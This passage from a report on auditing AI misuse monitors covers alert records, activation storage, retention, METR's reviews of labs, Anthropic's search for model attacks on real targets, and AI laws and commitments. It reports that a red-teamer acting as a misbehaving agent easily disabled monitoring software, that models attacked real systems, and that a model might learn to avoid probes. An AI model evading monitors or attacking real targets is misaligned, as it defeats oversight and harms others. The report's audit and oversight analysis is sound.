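How much staff time a record takes depends largely on who writes it. In the invented lab from earlier, analysts receive 581 alerts a day, of which 500 are false. If they spent ten minutes justifying each dismissal in prose, the lab would need 12 more analysts on top of its 21. Picking a reason from a list and adding one sentence might take 30 seconds, or about four hours a day for the whole team. Software can record the score, the threshold and the model version without taking any analyst time. Banks complain mostly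 about having to write prose, so their complaint gives labs little reason to keep fewer logs.

### What an alert record has to contain

A good record lets an auditor replay an alert, repeating each step to see whether it gives the same result. For a probe, that takes more than a score:

| Part of the record | Invented example | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Account 4471, contractor platform, 3 March, 14:02 | Which channel the request came through |
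| Input | Full text, with the developer's instructions and earlier turns | What the model read |
| Model | Version, fingerprint of the weights, number format | Which activations the text should produce |
| Probe | Version 12, layer 31, moving average | How the system turned activations into a score |
| Score and threshold | 0.62, alert above 0.50 | Why the alert fired |
| Response | Text monitor agreed, reply blocked | What the system did |
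| Reviewer | Analyst 8, on 5 March, read the full exchange | Who decided, and from what evidence |
| Disposition and reason | Dismissed, hired tester with contract on file | Why the case ended there |

Small omissions from a monitor's records can matter. After running the experiments described earlier, Gao found that a settings file specified an alert when a score equalled the threshold, but the mathematical guarantee held only for scores above it. Correcting this changed none of the test decisions, because no score fell exactly on a threshold. If the scores had been coarsely rounded, hundreds could have fallen exactly on one, and a record of the threshold alone wouldn't have shown how the system treated them.

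Gao also saved every prediction, threshold and case identity, so a program could recompute the published results. Recomputing them can catch an arithmetic mistake or a threshold that somebody changed after seeing the answers, but it can't show that the saved scores came from the model, because it starts from those scores.

The lab needs a shorter record of each exchange that raised no alert, with at least the source, the score and the versions. Otherwise an auditor can't sample exchanges that scored below the threshold, or tell a harmless exchange from one the probe never scored. The lab also needs a separate log of changes to thresholds and exemptions, with the name of the person who made each change.

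To make the records hard to alter unnoticed, the lab can compute a digital fingerprint of each day's log and give it to an outsider that evening. If anyone later edits the log, it will no longer match the fingerprint. But a fingerprint only protects what is in the log. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, the setting that turned off blocking also stopped the classifiers' flags from being saved, so a fingerprint would have shown only that an empty log had not been changed.

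### Storing activations or recomputing them

The most obvious way to preserve what a probe saw is to save the activations, but they take up an enormous amount of space:

storage = tokens × layers × numbers per activation × bytes per number

For a large model with about 8,000 numbers in each activation, at 2 bytes each, one token takes 16 kB per layer. The same token takes about 4 bytes as text. If the invented lab's 100 million daily exchanges average 2,000 tokens, and its model has 80 layers, the totals are:

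| What the lab keeps | Per exchange | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 kB | 0.8 TB |
| The probe's score for every token | 4 kB | 0.4 TB |
| Activations at one layer | 32 MB | 3,200 TB |
| Activations at all 80 layers | 2.56 GB | 256,000 TB |
| Activations at one layer, for the 50,090 alerts only | 32 MB | 1.6 TB |

Saving everything is impractical, but saving one layer for the alerts takes only twice as much space as the text of all traffic.

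The lab can usually avoid even that by recomputing activations when it needs them. As Gao points out, the material a fixed model reads completely determines its activations, so they contain no information that isn't already in the text and the weights. The lab can feed the model's saved answer back in word for word, so it doesn't matter that chance played a part when the model first wrote it. The lab only has to run the model as far as the probe's layer. For a probe at layer 31 of 80 in a model with 70 billion weights, a 2,000-token exchange takes roughly 110 trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern AI chip can do in less than a second. One chip could replay the day's 50,090 alerts in a few hours.

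Recomputing works only if the lab keeps every old version of the model. At 2 bytes a weight, each version takes 140 GB, as much as one layer's activations for about 4,400 exchanges. The lab also has to keep the exact instructions, attached files and software settings. Even then, the new score may differ slightly from the old one, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. A score of 0.5001 that triggered an alert might be recomputed as 0.4999. The lab should therefore keep the original score and decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a mismatch.

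An outside auditor probably won't get a copy of the model, but can recompute a score on a laptop using the saved activations and the probe's weights. Checking that the activations came from the saved text still requires running the model, so the auditor should choose which exchanges to rerun and watch the lab do it.

### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Banks must keep their suspicious activity reports and the supporting documents for five years. By default, Anthropic keeps records from its most capable models for 30 days, and it has fewer records from customers who store their own or have no retention. An auditor who visited every three months could replay only the latest third of the ordinary traffic since the last visit. If Anthropic had kept its contractors' conversations for only 30 days, its review of the eleven-month gap would have missed the first ten months.

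Longer retention exposes more private conversations to thieves, courts and curious staff. Storing activations instead of text wouldn't solve this, because someone who has the model may be able to reconstruct the text from them. A lab could keep scores and settings for years, the text of confirmed cases for nearly as long, and other text for a month. It would have to draw the auditor's random sample before deleting that other text, and store the sample separately.

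A lab can limit the auditor's access by providing a locked workspace for reading sampled exchanges with names removed, and by logging every file opened. But removing names can hide evidence. The auditor needs at least a consistent code for each person to notice that one person used 40 accounts.

### Do readable rules make alerts auditable?

GAVEL and GATEWATCH, the systems of readable activation rules, show a reviewer which concepts set off an alert. That makes the rule easier to criticise, but each concept's name is only a label on another classifier, which may detect something else. A detector called "personal information" might respond to the layout of a form and be set off by a blank tax return.

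The errors also accumulate. Suppose a rule fires when three concepts are present, and each detector is right 95% of the time when it fires. If their mistakes are independent, all three reasons are correct in only 86% of alerts (0.95³). The explanation would contain at least one false statement in about one alert in seven, and a hurried reviewer might believe it because the explanation is so clearly written.

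Checking a detector requires changing the concept it is meant to detect and nothing else. For example, a tester can take 100 emails that contain personal information, write a second version of each without it, and see whether the detector's response changes. A high score on a standard test can't replace this check. Gao cites research in which a detector with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.998 was not necessarily identifying malicious content.

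Gao sorts the evidence for a probe into three levels. At the lowest level, the probe ranks harmful cases above harmless ones on new data. At the middle level, it also improves on the best monitor that reads the text available at the same moment. At the top level, the whole alarm works with a threshold fixed in advance, enough independent cases and a false-alarm rate that stays within its limit. Two of the four sets of experiments reached the middle level, and the other two reached only the lowest. An auditor could ask a lab which level its evidence for each probe reaches. The answer would be more informative than a readable explanation.

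Readable rules make some faults easier to find. Anyone who compared TD's scenario for Zelle payments with Zelle's limits could see that the scenario would rarely trigger an alert. To find the same fault in a probe, an auditor has to plant examples and count the alerts.

### METR's reviews of AI labs

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published several reviews of how labs assess their own risks. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. METR says Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR (2026)).

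METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and so speed up dangerous developments. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. That evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace a junior researcher. The most reassuring answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

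METR's review of Anthropic's report shows why an outsider needs the underlying records, though it isn't about monitors. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model met the threshold. Five had at first answered otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with each. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published statement was inaccurate. Nobody could have discovered this from the public report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote two versions of the review. It asks readers to use the original version, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it (METR, 2026).

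The pilot's terms allowed Anthropic to veto the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. For a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company. METR says the companies decided which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed the result.

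METR has also tested monitors directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the software that watches such agents "with modest effort" (METR (2026)). METR doesn't say in its summary whether the software reads activations. If the software had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans. The weaknesses came to light only when somebody attacked the system, so inspecting past alerts could not have revealed them.

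These reviews happen only by invitation. Anthropic disclosed its eleven-month gap in the August 2026 Risk Report. thezvi notes that the trust that oversees the company had the power to request an outside review of that report but had not done so.

### Anthropic's search for attacks on real systems

Anthropic did its own look-back review in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked a real target. Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In a letter of 2 September, Congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't fully answered questions about which period, models and types of evaluation the search covered, or whether it could rule out further incidents.

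A fourth, from January 2026, was in the group of transcripts that the AI-run search had missed. Anthropic discovered the omission in August "while assembling transcripts to share with METR", so the outside investigation led to the discovery before it had properly begun. The mistake was in choosing what to search, and a bank's look-back can go wrong in the same way.

Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, but it still depended on what the transcripts contained. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs, which record the connections a computer makes. These logs would be a better check because they show connections to the outside world regardless of what the model writes.

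The saved transcripts let Anthropic correct its account. In July it had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic later reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and examined their activations. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that belief, and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' own words. The activations only weakly supported the new conclusion.

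Anthropic also ran monitors on the incidents to see which would have caught them. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth, and those in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Anthropic has published the transcript of the most serious incident, so outsiders can test their own text monitors on it, but they can't test a probe because they don't have the model.

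METR's agreement to investigate the incidents lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

### What laws and commitments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an AI office inside NYDFS, the agency that enforces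 Part 504.

One way for a company to show that it complies with the European Union's binding AI Act is to follow the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to keep monitoring risks after releasing a model, to give independent evaluators access and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

None of the three specifies a minimum detection rate, how much traffic a monitor must cover or what an alert record must contain. A company could satisfy them with text monitors, probes or some other method, and an inspector would have no equivalent of Part 504's end-to-end test to apply.

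The newest commitments come from the White House accord, in which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should monitor models' alignment and keep the models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

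Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the labs' pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The auditors may also start work a month before any audit standards exist, and each company will apply its own internal standards. A bank's examiner can compare the bank with a published rule and penalise it for withholding documents, as NYDFS did with Swedbank, whereas an auditor hired under the accord has only the access its contract grants.

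### What an auditor could verify

With good records and full cooperation, an auditor could settle some questions about a probe but not others:

| Question | Can an auditor verify it? |
|---|---|
| Which probe and threshold were in use on a given day? | Yes, from a change log whose fingerprints an outsider holds |
| Do the saved scores match the saved text? | Yes, by rerunning a random sample |
| Did all traffic reach the probe? | Mostly, by comparing its records with server or billing records kept by another team |
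| Were the analysts' dismissals reasonable? | Mostly, by rereading a sample, though experts may disagree |
| Does the probe catch known kinds of attack? | Yes, by planting examples |
| What share of real attacks does it catch? | Only roughly, and hardly at all if attacks are very rare |
| Has the model learned to avoid the probe? | No, though a monitor kept out of training may provide evidence |

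An auditor needs only a modest sample to check the saved scores. If the auditor reruns 299 randomly chosen records and every score matches, the formula for clean samples gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the records are wrong.

Finding missed attacks is far harder. The invented lab's monitor misses ten harmful exchanges a day among 100 million, or one in ten million. An auditor would have to read about 30 million randomly chosen exchanges to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor could therefore certify that a probe caught, say, 57 of 60 planted attacks of named kinds on a certain date, but would have no test to support a claim that it catches 95% of real misuse.
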